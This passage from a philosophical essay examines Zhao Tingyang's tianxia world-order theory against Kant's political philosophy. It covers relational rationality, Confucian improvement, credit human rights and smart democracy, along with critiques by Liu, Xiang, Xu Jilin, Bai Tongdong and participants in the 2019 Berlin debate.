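That last point seems unfair to Xu Jilin, who would be guilty whether he claimed superiority or rejected it. Chu has a better argument about peoples who refuse tianxia. Xu says that China suffered a traumatic loss of identity when it had to give up its own tradition. Chu asks what Xu would tell a people that rejects tianxia to avoid the same loss, and finds little sign that Xu has considered the question. Zhao faces the same difficulty. Chu adds that Zhao has repeatedly denied the charge of ethnocentrism, but mostly by denying or playing down the ethnocentrism of ancient China.

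The Taiwanese cultural theorist Joyce Liu goes further in *The Paradox of Tianxia Co-existence* (2026), arguing that ranking is part of how tianxia works. On her account, the centre of tianxia is an empty position that anyone strong enough can occupy. Whoever occupies it sees the world from there and divides it into inner and outer, high and low. Ancient texts arranged the peoples around the king in zones, each with its own duties of sacrifice and tribute. When the Mongols took the position, they created four classes with different access to office and different punishments, putting themselves at the top and the southern Chinese at the bottom. The Qianlong emperor of the Qing declared that he was the common ruler of all under heaven and that he made no distinction between his peoples, but after destroying the Dzungars he wrote a poem celebrating the entry of new lands into the register of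 the civilised.

Liu proposes to study tianxia from the position of its "surplus" (yu), a term she takes from the seventeenth-century thinker Fang Yizhi. The surplus is what a claim to include everything obscures. She objects that the idea of having no outside overlooks how differently the included peoples are placed. Someone who doesn't recognise these differences won't hear other peoples or make room for them. A foreign people can at least object as foreigners, but in an order that includes everyone, the centre can answer every objection by pointing out that it already includes those who object.

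### Zhao's and Xiang's replies

Zhao denies that tianxia ranks peoples as an empire does. According to Liu, he holds that it has only degrees of closeness, with frontiers but no boundaries, and that any people in the world may come to govern. He adds that the future system would be shared and friendly, and therefore anti-imperialist.

Zhao's point about who may govern has some force. Mongols and Manchus did rule as Sons of Heaven, whereas no Indian could have become the British king-emperor. But opening the highest position to every people doesn't protect those who fail to win it, such as the southern Chinese under the Mongols. Zhao also describes his future order as a system of guardianship over the world. That word is awkward in a reply to Kant, who complained in his essay on enlightenment about guardians who keep people dependent by persuading them that thinking for themselves is dangerous.

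*Re-Worlding China* suggests separating tianxia from China. It defines tianxia as a system in which "all are bound to relate", and in which strangers build relationships through ritual, gifts and patience, without first agreeing on principles. That would answer the charge that the order belongs to China. It would give less support to Zhao's argument, because a habit of exchanging gifts is not a world institution, and a people that is bound to relate still has no right to refuse.

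Shuchen Xiang (2023), in *Tianxia and Its Decolonial Counterparts*, defends Zhao against the charge that tianxia favours an ethnic group. Xiang compares tianxia with the hopes of anti-colonial thinkers in the global south for a world without races, in which cultures blend. In Xiang's interpretation, the traditional name for China, *huaxia*, meant civilisation and belonged to no single people. Anyone could become Chinese by becoming civilised, which meant being able to embrace the whole world. Xiang also wants to add culture (*wen*) to Zhao's definition of tianxia.

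Xiang's standard improves on a hierarchy of birth. Kant thought that a people could never agree to a hereditary ruling class, but they might agree to a distinction that anyone can earn. The standard also explains how northern conquerors could inherit the Chinese throne. But it is still named after one civilisation, and a people can fail to meet it. A community that wants to keep its culture apart, as some religious communities do, would count as less civilised because it doesn't embrace the rest.

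While foreign countries exist, such a community can ignore the verdict or move away. In a tianxia with no outside, the centre would judge whether the community's government is legitimate, and it could use the same standard.

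## Does minimising mutual harm limit what a ruler may do?

The centre of a complete tianxia would have no foreign rival to restrain it, so much would depend on how its rulers choose to behave. Zhao hopes that relational rationality and the standard of Confucian improvement will guide them.

Zhao defended both on 4 November 2019, when philosophers met at the Free University of Berlin to discuss the German edition of his book. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records some of the objections and his replies. Zhao told the meeting that he had long believed in Kant's theory of peace, but gave it up because he came to think it works only between states with similar values, religions and political systems. He wanted a rule that would also work between peoples who share none of these.

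### How strict is the priority?

In Berlin, Zhao defined relational rationality as putting the minimising of mutual hostility before the maximising of exclusive interests. He contrasted it with individual rationality, in which each person tries to get as much as possible for himself. In the 2024 interview, he used almost the same words and added that relational reasoning favours everyone's long-term interests.

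On the strictest reading, any reduction in hostility, however small, outranks any gain, however large. One of Zhao's arguments supports this reading. He says nobody can exist without other people, so anyone who wants to go on existing has to put mutual security first. But he also told Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, that relational rationality belongs alongside individual rationality and balances its selfishness rather than replacing it. This is a weaker demand than always overriding self-interest.

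The definition also leaves open whether reducing hostility comes before a benefit that everyone shares. It only puts reducing hostility ahead of exclusive interests, meaning what one party gains for itself.

Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel doubted that Zhao needed a new kind of rationality. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that self-interested people do best as "constrained maximisers", who follow basic rules so that others will keep cooperating with them. If Gauthier is right, individual rationality can produce trust by itself.

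Zhao answered by contrasting individual and relational rationality. Individual rationality may lead to a fair division (1 + 1 = 2), to mutual ruin (1 − 1 = 0) or to one side taking everything (2 + 0 = 2). Relational rationality aims at the deliberately false sum 1 + 1 = 3, because people who fully trust each other have almost no transaction costs and can count on each other's help. His example was Chinese villagers who used to build one another's houses and bring in one another's harvests without payment, and without minding who gained more.

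The villagers in this example could protect themselves in a way Zhao doesn't mention, by no longer helping a neighbour who never helped them. The subjects of a world government lack this protection because there is no other government they could cooperate with instead.

### Confucian improvement

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Zhao wants a stronger condition. In a 2008 Chinese paper, he writes it as x+ if and only if y+, meaning that X's situation improves exactly when Y's does. He named the standard after Confucius's saying that whoever wants to establish himself should help others to establish themselves.

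Suppose A and B both start at 5.

| Result | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A 8, B 5 | Yes | No |
| A 8, B 6 | Yes | Yes |
| A 50, B 5.1 | Yes | Yes |
| A 4, B 4 | No | No |

A policy that moves A from 5 to 8 and leaves B at 5 is a Pareto improvement, because nobody loses. It fails Zhao's test because only A gains.

Strictly speaking, "if and only if" would not exclude the last result, where both lose, because the condition also holds when neither improves. Zhao's Berlin wording does exclude it. He says there that Confucian improvement is equivalent to everyone making a Pareto improvement at the same time, so everyone has to gain.

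The standard forbids a ruler to enrich himself while his subjects gain nothing, as many despots have done. But it sets no minimum for the subjects' share, so a ruler who gains 45 units while they gain 0.1 still complies.

Pfannkuche objected that even slavery allows Pareto improvements. The stronger standard also allows improvements under slavery, since a good harvest can leave both master and slave better fed. Gosepath added that Confucian improvement doesn't guarantee that people improve equally or reach an equal level of well-being. Zhao conceded that it could not produce a completely just or equal society, and claimed only that it was better than the other welfare standards economists use. He also warned that too much enthusiasm for equality was a sweet poison that might destroy civilisation.

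The standard can also protect a despot, which is a worse problem. Suppose a reform would free his political prisoners and leave him neither better nor worse off. It would be a Pareto improvement, but it would fail Zhao's test because the ruler would not gain. If the reform instead left him worse off by reducing his power, it would fail both tests. Most limits on a despot's power leave him no better off, so a rule that everyone must gain would block them.

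Zhao could reply that a ruler who understands his own interests will see that he gains from a freer and more stable country. Some rulers might see this, but others would disagree about what their interests are, and the standard offers no way to overrule them.

### The ruler as a player

Zhao's 2008 English paper states the standard for "any two players X and Y", where X helps Y to improve because that is the best way for X to improve too. This makes sense for two farmers or two sub-states dealing with each other, but a despot sets the rules for the players instead of being one of them.

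Zhao sees this danger in the case of the United States. He warns in the same paper that the world would become totally disordered if one player could also make the rules. But the Zhou centre had its own land and army, so it too was a player that made the rules. He adds that fair play is not enough, because people also want to be free to replace a game that a dominant power has forced on them with a better one. A despot would violate that principle, but the subjects would need some institution through which to make the choice.

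One can try to apply Zhao's formula to the ruler by calling him X and his subjects Y. If he ruins them, he loses their taxes and labour, so his fortune rises and falls with theirs. But something has to enforce this connection. Fear of foreign rivals used to help enforce it, and in tianxia the armies of the sub-states might help. Where neither is strong enough, a ruler can live well among poor subjects. Zhao's formula describes a society in which people's fortunes already depend on one another, but it gives a ruler no reason to make his own depend on anyone else's.

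Zhao has another test that might supply a reason. In the Chinese paper he argues that a way of treating others is sound only if they accept it and nobody would be harmed if everyone imitated it. Selfishness fails, because a person who grabs what he can gains nothing once everyone else does the same. The test is persuasive among equals, but a ruler need not fear imitation, because his subjects can't answer his censorship by censoring him or his tax by taxing him. The requirement that others accept his conduct still applies, but someone has to find out whether they do.

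Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden asked Zhao about enforcement. She said that people who cooperate need some assurance that others will too, and asked whether this assurance would come from a central power that punishes anyone who refuses, from altruism, or from cooperation that becomes stable on its own.

Zhao thought altruism too rare and fragile to rely on. He said stable rules come either from long-established custom or from a strong authority. He distrusted democracy, and he also distrusted political authority because it could become a dictatorship. He hoped for a world constitution based on his "smart democracy", but admitted that he had no practical strategy. His answer brings back Kant's problem of the master who needs a master. A central power could make everyone else follow relational rationality, but nobody could make the central power follow it.

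Gosepath warned that if one member of a group can dominate the others for a long time, it may be rational for him to keep doing so. An ideology can make his rule look justified, and some of the others will submit in return for small favours. Zhao agreed completely about the danger. He replied that morality exists only in societies where everyone is weak, and that humanity is lucky that everyone is weak.

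Every individual may be vulnerable, since even a king can be attacked in his sleep. But a government with an army and a police force is much less vulnerable than any person. If Zhao is right that people are moral because they are weak, the central government will have the least reason to follow his rule of minimising mutual harm, even though its compliance matters most.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

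An invented example shows how much depends on the definition of harm. Two communities must choose between allowing open criticism and censoring it. Open criticism causes each community 2 units of friction and brings each 5 units of benefit, because people find and correct mistakes. Censorship causes each community 1 unit of friction and brings each 3 units of benefit.

| Policy | Harm to each | Benefit to each | Balance |
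|---|---|---|---|
| Open criticism | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Censorship, if silencing people is no harm | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Censorship, if silencing people is a harm of 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Someone who always puts harm first has to choose censorship, because it causes 1 unit of harm and open criticism causes 2. Both communities would be better off with open criticism, but under this rule benefits count only when the harms are equal. The choice reverses if being silenced is itself counted as a harm of more than 1 unit. At 3 units, for example, censorship causes 4 units of harm in total. An official who is allowed to set this number can therefore decide the policy while following the rule exactly.

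The example also brings Zhao's two standards into conflict. If silencing people does not count as harm, a change from censorship to open criticism moves each community from 2 to 3. That is a Confucian improvement, but it increases friction, so a rule that strictly puts minimising harm first forbids it.

Zhao could answer this by pointing to the word "exclusive" in his definition. Both communities benefit from open criticism, so it isn't an exclusive interest and need not give way to security. This is a fair reading of his words and a better rule, but it gives up the strict priority of security. It also works only while the two communities are the only parties. If the officials whom people criticise count as a third party and gain nothing from criticism, ending censorship is no longer a Confucian improvement.

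Zhao does have a principle that seems to settle who defines harm. Under the traditional golden rule, people must not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. In the interview, Zhao revises the rule so that people must not do to others what those others would not want. A censor could then no longer claim that silencing people harms nobody, because the people he silences would decide whether it harmed them. But the community they criticise could object to the criticism on the same grounds, so the revised rule gives both sides a veto.

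In his reply to Pfannkuche, Zhao let someone other than the people themselves judge what is good for them. He said that people's hearts are not the same as their desires, just as a teacher tries to give students good knowledge that they may not want to learn. People want far more than they need, and the world can't satisfy all their wants. This reasoning is sensible for energy or water, but a censor can also use it to claim that people want to criticise and need harmony.

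Pfannkuche found Zhao's account of legitimacy circular. A system of rules is legitimate if everyone agrees to it. Since people never all agree, a majority has to be enough. But a majority may choose badly, so the rules must express people's hearts. Rules that do this turn out to be laws that are good for everyone and that everyone would therefore accept, which leads back to unanimous agreement. Zhao admitted this and said that philosophical theories probably can't avoid such circles. But a subject who thinks the ruler has misjudged people's hearts still needs evidence from outside the circle, such as the result of a vote, and Zhao distrusts votes.

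Zhao's smart democracy lets experts overrule a vote. In Berlin he traced this to the ancient statesman Jizi, who advised the Zhou to take five votes on difficult questions. The ruler, the ministers and the people had one vote each, as did two kinds of divination. If both divinations were unfavourable, the proposal failed even when the ruler, ministers and people all supported it. Zhao replaces the diviners with two expert committees, which he wants to be free from control by governments and parties. Independent experts would be better judges of harm than the ruler's own officials. But if they could reject open criticism as unworkable, they would in effect be deciding how much silencing it harms other people.

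Robin Celikates, also of the Free University, raised the general question of who would finally define harmony and the common interests of humanity, and whether defining them was itself a political act. Zhao replied that "harmony" is a misleading translation of a word that means compatibility. He wanted to derive such values from the conditions under which people can exist together, because otherwise they would become one more political position. His reply explains what he means by harmony, but people who agree on the meaning can still disagree about whether a particular newspaper threatens it.

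### Kant on the fatherly ruler

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant imagined a government that treats its subjects as a father treats children too young to know what helps or harms them. The subjects must wait for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy, and can only hope that he is kind enough to want their happiness. Kant called this paternal government "the greatest despotism thinkable".

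Kant called a kind ruler a greater despot than a cruel one because the subjects of a fatherly government have no rights at all. They may live comfortably, but only as a favour that the ruler can withdraw whenever he changes his mind. Fang takes the remark to show that Kant worried less about particular policies than about the basic principles of a system.

Relational rationality need not be paternal. Two communities that agree not to insult each other's saints are treating each other as equals. Relational rationality becomes paternal when someone above them decides what harms them and they cannot correct him.

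Zhao made this more likely in his English paper of 2008, where he cited with approval the Confucian principle of running the state, and even all under heaven, as one runs a family. Gosepath objected that Confucian ethics assumes the father knows best, and likewise that the political authority knows what is best for the people. If the people can't judge this for themselves, they can't tell whether their ruler is good, and if they can, it is unclear why they should have to obey him.

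Zhao answered that he agreed about the hierarchy and was trying to remove it from the theory. He also said that tianxia was a political concept, independent of ethical judgements, which is a considerable change from 2008, when he tied politics to ethics. By giving up the family as his model, he would avoid the most obvious form of Kant's charge, but he would still have to say who may overrule the centre when it misjudges what is harmful.

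Under Kant's own principle of equal freedom, people may pursue happiness however they like, provided they leave everyone else the same freedom under a general law. Everyone can criticise everyone else without taking away anybody's freedom to do the same, so a government that follows this principle has no ground for banning criticism, even if the ban applies equally to everyone. It doesn't need to measure how much being silenced hurts people to reach that conclusion.

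Under Kant's principle, a judge still has to decide when criticism has become a threat, and people could respect one another's freedom perfectly while remaining hostile. Zhao is right that the villagers who helped with the harvest had more than this respect. But the law can protect people's freedom without first deciding what makes them happy, whereas a government that minimises harm has to decide what harms them.

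Hans Feger, who chaired the discussion in Berlin, drew the sharpest comparison with Kant. He said that Kant starts from individuals who determine their own will, while Chinese tradition defines people by their duties within relationships. He added that Confucian values had in this way become a means of maintaining autocratic rule.

In the debate, Zhao conceded that the lack of a concept of autonomy had caused China many disasters, and that Chinese philosophy should adopt the concept because a good society needs it. If autonomy took priority over reducing hostility, a ruler could not take away people's freedom for the sake of calm. But Zhao proposed to keep Kant's imperative for individuals and add another for relationships, and did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

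### Rights on credit

If people had a right to speak, no official could decide that silencing them does no harm. Christian Neuhäuser of the Technical University of Dortmund asked Zhao whether tianxia would give everyone equal rights, and which ones. Zhao answered with his theory of "credit human rights", published in 2007. Under this theory, everyone receives all human rights at birth as an advance, and keeps them on condition that they respect the same rights in others. Anyone who violates another person's right loses that right himself, because Zhao treats the violation as a decision to give it up.

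Zhao thinks unconditional rights favour wrongdoers. He says that sending a murderer to prison for seven years absurdly treats those years as equal to a whole life. He also argues that duties must come first because they logically entail rights, while rights do not entail duties in the same strong sense.

In a passage Fang quotes from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls freedom the only original right, which belongs to every human being by virtue of being human and so is not an advance. He thought that murderers had to die and that a criminal could lose his standing as a citizen. Both philosophers therefore let people forfeit rights, but Kant insists that a court must first find the person guilty, and that no crime forfeits the protection against being treated as a mere thing.

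Chinese critics had attacked an earlier version of Zhao's theory, which he called "paid human rights" and published in 1996. It required people to make themselves moral persons to keep their rights. In *Free Human Rights and "Laymanism"* (1997), the legal scholar Qiu Ben objected that newborns have human rights but can't fulfil any duties. He also feared that moral standards vary so much that people could abuse them to grant or remove rights as they pleased. And he thought the theory was unnecessary, because universal rights already include a duty to respect everyone else's.

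Zhao's later idea of an advance at birth answers the objection about newborns. In Berlin he also made the loss of a right depend on violating someone else's, and didn't mention a test of moral character. That reduces the room for abuse but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide whether a violation has taken place. Qiu also leaves a dangerous gap, since he would let the law take away the rights of a person so bad that he no longer legally counts as human.

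Zhao doesn't say who would decide whether a person had violated a right, which of his own rights corresponded to it, and whether he could ever get it back. The corresponding right looks easy to identify in a case of murder, but Zhao supports abolishing the death penalty, so he can't think that the state should always take what a criminal has forfeited. It is much harder to identify in a case of speech, where an official could claim that a critic had violated a community's right to respect and had therefore lost his own right to speak. Because Zhao treats the loss as automatic, the official could even say that the critic's own act, rather than the state, had taken the right away.

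The same theory could justify action against a despot. A ruler who imprisons people without cause violates their right to liberty, so he should lose his own, and somebody should be entitled to arrest him. Kant did not allow anyone to coerce the head of state, so on this point credit human rights would restrain a ruler more than Kant's theory does.

But someone other than the ruler would have to declare that his right had lapsed. In his 2008 Chinese paper, Zhao asks defenders of human rights who has the final say, and on what basis, about which rights are inviolable and how to settle conflicts between them. He needs to answer the same question about his own theory.

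## Would cultural difference and public criticism survive?

Under Zhao's ethics, a ruler alone judges what harms his subjects unless something outside him can correct his judgement. Kant looked for such correction in the differences between peoples, which he thought would keep any one power from absorbing them all, and in open discussion, which he thought would restrain the rulers each people already had.

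### Language and religion as barriers

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant remarks that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world. He says nature prevents this by keeping peoples apart through differences of language and religion. He admits these differences also cause mutual hatred and pretexts for war, but he prefers that risk to the peace of a despotism, which he calls "the graveyard of freedom". He expects peoples to agree more on principles as they become more civilised, and hopes that peace will then rest on lively competition between them rather than on the exhaustion of them all.

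Kant doesn't explain how differences of language and religion obstruct a conqueror, but the reason is probably that a foreign ruler has to govern people who can't read his decrees and who trust their own priests more than his officials. This makes an empire difficult but not impossible to run, as the Romans and the Habsburgs showed.

Kant did not value religious variety for its own sake. In a footnote he calls "difference of religion" an odd phrase, as odd as speaking of "different moralities". He thought only one religion was valid for everyone, and that the various faiths and holy books were vehicles for it that change with time and place. So if peoples come to agree on principles, as he hoped, religion will do less to keep them apart.

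Language differences hinder anyone trying to conquer the world, but they could also protect an established world state by making it harder for critics to rouse the public. Someone who exposes an abuse in Tamil will not reach many readers of Portuguese, while the government can employ as many translators as it likes. Software can now translate a newspaper in seconds, but people still need a reason to read about a distant province.

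### The minister's soup

Zhao argues that a harmonious world needs difference. His 2008 paper retells a conversation from the *Zuozhuan* that he dates to about 530 BC. A duke said he preferred people who shared his opinions, and took their agreement for harmony. His minister Yanzi disagreed, saying that a good soup needs many ingredients that improve one another, and that nobody would enjoy water seasoned with more water. He applied this to government ("Only one voice will make bad politics," in Zhao's translation), because an opinion that differs from the ruler's can correct it.

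Zhao finds the same idea in the *Guoyu*, another early collection of speeches. Shi Bo, a court historian, argues there that things flourish when they differ and improve one another, and die out when they are all the same. He says that wise kings therefore marry women from other states and choose ministers who disagree with them, and that "uniformity makes no culture".

In the *Guoyu*, Shi Bo makes this speech to explain why the Zhou royal house is about to fall. He says the king has driven away honest advisers and surrounded himself with flatterers. Invaders killed the king in 771 BC, and whoever wrote the speech down probably knew that. Still, the king in the story heads the system Zhao takes as his model, and nothing in that system made him listen to honest advisers.

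Zhao's argument gives rulers a good reason to value cultural difference, but it doesn't replace Kant's barrier to a single world power. Kant wanted differences to keep peoples apart, whereas the ingredients in Yanzi's analogy are useful because a cook combines them. Tianxia could preserve every language and still remove that barrier, since Zhao wants all their speakers to live under one institution.

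Yanzi also had a position that most critics lack, as a minister speaking to a duke who could dismiss him. Kant's scholar needs no invitation and publishes for anyone who can read. A ruler could follow Yanzi's advice by keeping a few blunt ministers and still ban every newspaper.

### Three kinds of difference

A world order may contain many cultures, many political systems, or many individuals who dissent from the culture they grew up in, and it can have one without the others. Xu Jilin (2018), in *The New Tianxia*, praises the Qing dynasty for presenting its ruler to the Chinese as emperor, to the Mongols as Great Khan and to the Tibetans as the bodhisattva Manjusri. Yet the dynasty that accommodated these different cultures and religions executed the scholar Wang Xihou in 1777 over a dictionary in which he had criticised an imperial one and printed the emperors' personal names.

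Zhao protects cultures best. His sub-states keep their own customs and values. In his 2006 paper, he adds that tianxia may only set an example and must never become missionary. He cites the *Book of Rites* for the view that people may learn values from others but may not impose their own. Interviewed by the sociologist Sari Hanafi in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024), he gives popular religion in China as an example. Outside the Muslim areas, he says, most people don't hate other people's gods and often add them to their own.

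That kind of tolerance suits believers who can accept additional gods. It is harder for a community that thinks all other gods are false, and Zhao's exception for the Muslim areas suggests that he knows this. In his 2006 paper, Zhao writes that nothing in the world counts as unacceptable, however strange it may seem, but also that anything against the world's wholeness and harmony is politically unacceptable. Suppose a religion forbids its members to marry outsiders or take disputes to foreign judges. An official could use the first statement to defend the religion and the second to suppress it.

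Political systems get less protection, because the centre judges each government's legitimacy and Zhao wants every level to follow one way of governing. In 2006 he compared the "uniformity of society" he wanted with the uniformity of nature, which is hard to reconcile with Shi Bo's warning. He does tell Hanafi that Han China reduced conflict by practising "one country, many systems", but under his theory a sub-state whose system differs from the centre's has no right to refuse a change.

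Kant's ban on forcible interference would protect a sub-state that governs itself badly. In his view, such a state serves as a warning to its neighbours and does them no wrong.

Individuals who dissent from their own culture are the least secure under tianxia. Zhao wrote in 2006 that interfering with an individual's liberty might be an unacceptable political mistake, but damaging harmony is the first political mistake. He rejects the charge that Chinese philosophy neglects individuals. He says it values them but doesn't start from them, because politics concerns relations between people and nobody can be happy amid disorder.

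This defends Zhao against the charge of indifference, but it doesn't help a woman who rejects her sub-state's marriage customs. The more the centre respects a culture, the more freely that culture can discipline its members. If the centre intervenes to protect her, it gains power over the culture. Free migration would let her leave, but she would have to give up her home and family. Other federations face the same dilemma, and many respond by guaranteeing everyone a few rights that no member state may remove. Zhao's list of the centre's powers and the sub-states' duties includes no such rights.

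### How would anyone know people's hearts?

Zhao relies on the shared assent he calls "people's hearts" rather than on public judgement. In 2006 he described two tests. Someone who founds a new order must rescue people from a terrible situation, and most of them must welcome him. Someone who already rules must maintain the order that most people want. Zhao accepts social trends and pledges of allegiance, rather than votes, as evidence of support.

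Zhao writes that knowing what the public wants has never been a problem for Chinese minds, because they thought the evidence was obvious. He says they worried more about whether the elite sincerely cared for the people.

The *Guoyu* tells how King Li of Zhou, in the ninth century BC, mistook his subjects' silence for an end to criticism. He employed a shaman to identify his critics and killed those the shaman named. People stopped talking and only exchanged glances in the street. The king was delighted and told the Duke of Shao that he had ended criticism. The duke answered that the king had only blocked it, and that blocking people's mouths is more dangerous than damming a river. Three years later the people drove the king out.

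King Li observed a social trend, his subjects' silence, and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Frightened people and contented people may both obey, so a ruler who punishes critics loses the best way to tell them apart. Modern rulers have made the same mistake even with far more informers. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had a large secret police, summoned a crowd in Bucharest to cheer him. The crowd jeered, and he fled the next day.

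A ruler could therefore claim to have won people's hearts without asking anyone, and nothing short of a revolt would show that he was wrong. Zhao reasonably complains that money and misleading media spoil elections, but they can spoil his alternative too. A television station that misleads people before they vote can also mislead them into sincerely supporting a ruler, and an honest observer would then report that he has their support.

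Zhao's concern with sincerity separates him further from Kant. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that even a race of devils could organise a state, as long as they could think. Each devil would want laws for everyone and secretly hope to exempt himself, so they would need a constitution under which their selfish aims checked one another. Kant didn't want people's safety to depend on their rulers' sincerity, because nobody can inspect it.

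Tianxia could still be useful to critics. The Stanford literary scholar Ban Wang (2016), in *Tianxia: Imperial Ambition or Cosmopolitanism?*, reports Callahan's charge that Zhao puts order above freedom and elite government above democracy, but defends tianxia as a public standard. He argues that a coercive state may use it to disguise private interests, but the state's critics can invoke the same principles against its abuses. The Duke of Shao did something similar when he told a Zhou king how a king ought to treat criticism. He could say this to the king's face because he was a duke, while the king's men killed less important people who said such things.

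Zhao also doubts how much public discussion can achieve. In a 2008 paper, he objected to Habermas that even ideal communication might bring people to understand one another without accepting one another. This is often true of religious disputes. But even if public criticism never produces agreement, it can restrain a ruler who hears it and has reason to fear it. Zhao didn't reject discussion altogether, and he ended the paper by suggesting that a good world could combine tianxia with the Greek agora.

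### Smart democracy and its critics

Smart democracy, whose voting rules Zhao explained to Hanafi, is his most detailed attempt to give the public a voice. He thinks powerful interests sell illusions to the public and create a single common opinion, a condition he calls "publicracy". Publicracy uses the same procedures as democracy, so people can hardly tell the two apart.

Under his remedy, each person's negative vote cancels someone's positive one, and the candidate with the highest net score wins. In his example, candidate A gets 51 per cent for and 31 per cent against, a net score of 20. Candidate B gets 41 per cent for and 11 per cent against, and wins with a net score of 30. If the net scores are equal, the candidate with more votes in favour wins. A scientific committee can veto the result, and votes on that committee are weighted by knowledge.

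The vote against would help keep out a demagogue whom a third of the country fears, but it could also keep out people who expose abuses, because they make enemies. Suppose a reformer who has accused several officials of corruption gets 45 per cent for and 35 per cent against, while a rival who has offended hardly anyone gets 25 per cent for and 5 per cent against. The rival wins, with a net 20 per cent to the reformer's 10. Yanzi wanted the ruler to hear disagreeable opinions, but this rule would favour candidates who avoid expressing them.

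Hanafi asked who would choose the experts, since experts have political loyalties too. Zhao admitted there was no perfect solution and suggested relying on reputation, for instance by appointing leading scientists who have won important prizes. He hoped they would be honest and said there were ways to cut secret financial links.

Reputation is a sensible test where rivals are free to attack it. A scientist has earned some trust if critics have tried for twenty years to prove him wrong and failed. If the government silences those critics, nobody can know whether he deserves that trust. The committee's quality therefore depends on open criticism, which the voting rules do not protect.

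Zhao describes the scheme as about 50 per cent modern democracy, 30 per cent Jizi's ancient method of consultation and 20 per cent Plato's philosopher king. Kant gives philosophers only an advisory role. In a half-joking "secret article" of *Perpetual Peace*, he says that states preparing for war should consult philosophers, which requires only letting them speak openly, but need not follow their advice. He trusted philosophers partly because he thought them incapable of the intrigues that propaganda requires, but he believed that power would corrupt their judgement. Zhao's committee has the final say, so by Kant's reasoning its members would be less trustworthy than if they only published their views.

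Hanafi also raised the question of critics. He grew up in Syria, where the ruling Baath party called its system "popular democracy" but allowed barely any free expression and no party that rejected its ideology. He listed the freedoms associated with liberal democracy, including speech, press and assembly, and asked where smart democracy stood between the liberal and popular traditions. Zhao called the question sharp but answered that people rank values differently and that labels such as "liberal" and "popular" may increase conflict, so he would rather improve the system's intelligence than rely on declared values. He did not say whether a newspaper could attack the committee or whether people could form a party to oppose it.

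Zhao is warmer about protest movements, which he respects as "spontaneous democracy". But he fears that unreasonable passion may lead them to demand more than a state can afford, and he prefers a "cool democracy" based on knowledge. A government short of money may well have to refuse protesters' demands, but Zhao should say that this doesn't entitle it to stop them from protesting.

Zhao tells Hanafi that he has limited himself to the voting system for now, and he could add a free press without changing the rules for counting votes. Until he does, smart democracy lets people choose between proposals but doesn't guarantee that they will hear criticism of those proposals.

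### Xu Jilin's tianxia without a centre

Xu Jilin published his essay in Chinese in 2015, when he was worried about ethnic conflict in Tibet and Xinjiang and about the fears of China's neighbours. David Ownby, who translated his essays, describes him in *Introduction to Xu Jilin* as a critic of the idea that China's history and culture make it an exception. Xu wants to keep the universal outlook of tianxia but drop the centre, so he adds the equality of sovereign states. In his version, each nation's claim to govern itself rests on its own character, and no longer on a mandate heaven gives to one people.

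Xu borrows the idea of an "overlapping consensus" from Rawls, who used it for principles that people with different religions and philosophies can each support for their own reasons. Xu thinks a country needs substantial common values to hold together, but civilisations can share only a minimal ethics. He finds a single homogeneous world state "always terrifying", however ideal the state, and says that a world of many cultures needs a Kantian order of lasting peace to prevent massacres.

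Xu's order protects cultures and political systems better than Zhao's theory does, because no centre can withdraw its recognition from a government. It also largely avoids Kant's objection, since Xu proposes no supreme power. But without such a power, his order has much the same weakness as Kant's league. Xu says that universal civilisation limits national sovereignty, yet he provides no institution to enforce the limit against a powerful state.

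A minimal ethics also gives individuals little protection. It contains only what the main civilisations already accept, so if several of them censor the press, it can't require a free press. Xu puts freedom, the rule of law and democracy at the core of modern civilisation and says China has failed to adopt them. But he doesn't think peace requires all three. He thinks a benevolent, undemocratic China could help rebuild order in East Asia if it had the rule of law at home and basically respected international rules.

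Inside China, Xu wants equal citizenship under a constitution and collective rights that protect minorities' religions and languages. He would extend "one country, two systems", the formula for Hong Kong's autonomy, to the border regions. Hong Kong's autonomy has since proved fragile. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city without a vote in its legislature, saying it had to restore order after the protests of 2019. A year later *Apple Daily*, a newspaper critical of both the Beijing and Hong Kong governments, closed after police arrested its senior staff and the authorities froze its assets. A tianxia centre could likewise restrict the autonomy it granted its sub-states, unless they could hold it to its promise.

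### Bai Tongdong puts rights first

Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes changes to both the world order and voting. Bai (2022), in *A Moderate, A-metaphysical, and Hierarchical Proposal to Save Liberal Orders*, summarises his "Confucian New Tian Xia" model. He starts from Mencius's view that everyone feels some compassion for strangers. This compassion is weak, but people can strengthen it in the family and gradually extend it to the whole world. They would still care more for those closest to them, so Bai keeps separate states and rejects cosmopolitanism, but he expects states to look beyond their own interests.

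Bai proposes a mixed government at home. People take full part in decisions in their local communities, while at higher levels officials chosen for merit can check the popular will. This resembles Zhao's smart democracy, and Bai shares Zhao's doubts about relying on "one person, one vote". But Bai calls liberalism the "real gem" of liberal democracy and wants to preserve the rule of law and basic rights by limiting democracy. If those rights include free expression, a critic in Bai's state could publish without winning any election or persuading any expert, which Zhao's scheme does not guarantee.

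Bai wants Confucians to be able to support rights without accepting Kant's idea of autonomy. He suggests restating rights as duties, treating them as a fallback, or connecting them with a higher Confucian good. This could win support for a free press among people who find Kant's philosophy foreign. But a right that serves a higher good is easier to restrict, because an official can argue that censorship would serve that good better.

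Yarren Hominh, one of Bai's critics, argues that capitalism trains people to put their own interests first, so even a Confucian meritocracy would decay into an oligarchy. Bai replies that those with greater moral and intellectual capacities should have a bigger voice until everyone has reached the same level. But these people may also be the ones who decide whether the others have caught up, and they would lose their advantage by saying yes. Firm legal rights would at least let the others dispute the decision in public.

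Bai holds that "humane responsibility overrides sovereignty", so a government that fails its people badly enough may lose its protection from foreign intervention. Kant's rule against forcibly interfering in another state's constitution is stricter. Bai's principle could help people whose ruler is starving them, but it could also give strong states a pretext to attack weak ones. Because Bai's proposal keeps separate states, opponents of an intervention could at least condemn it from abroad.

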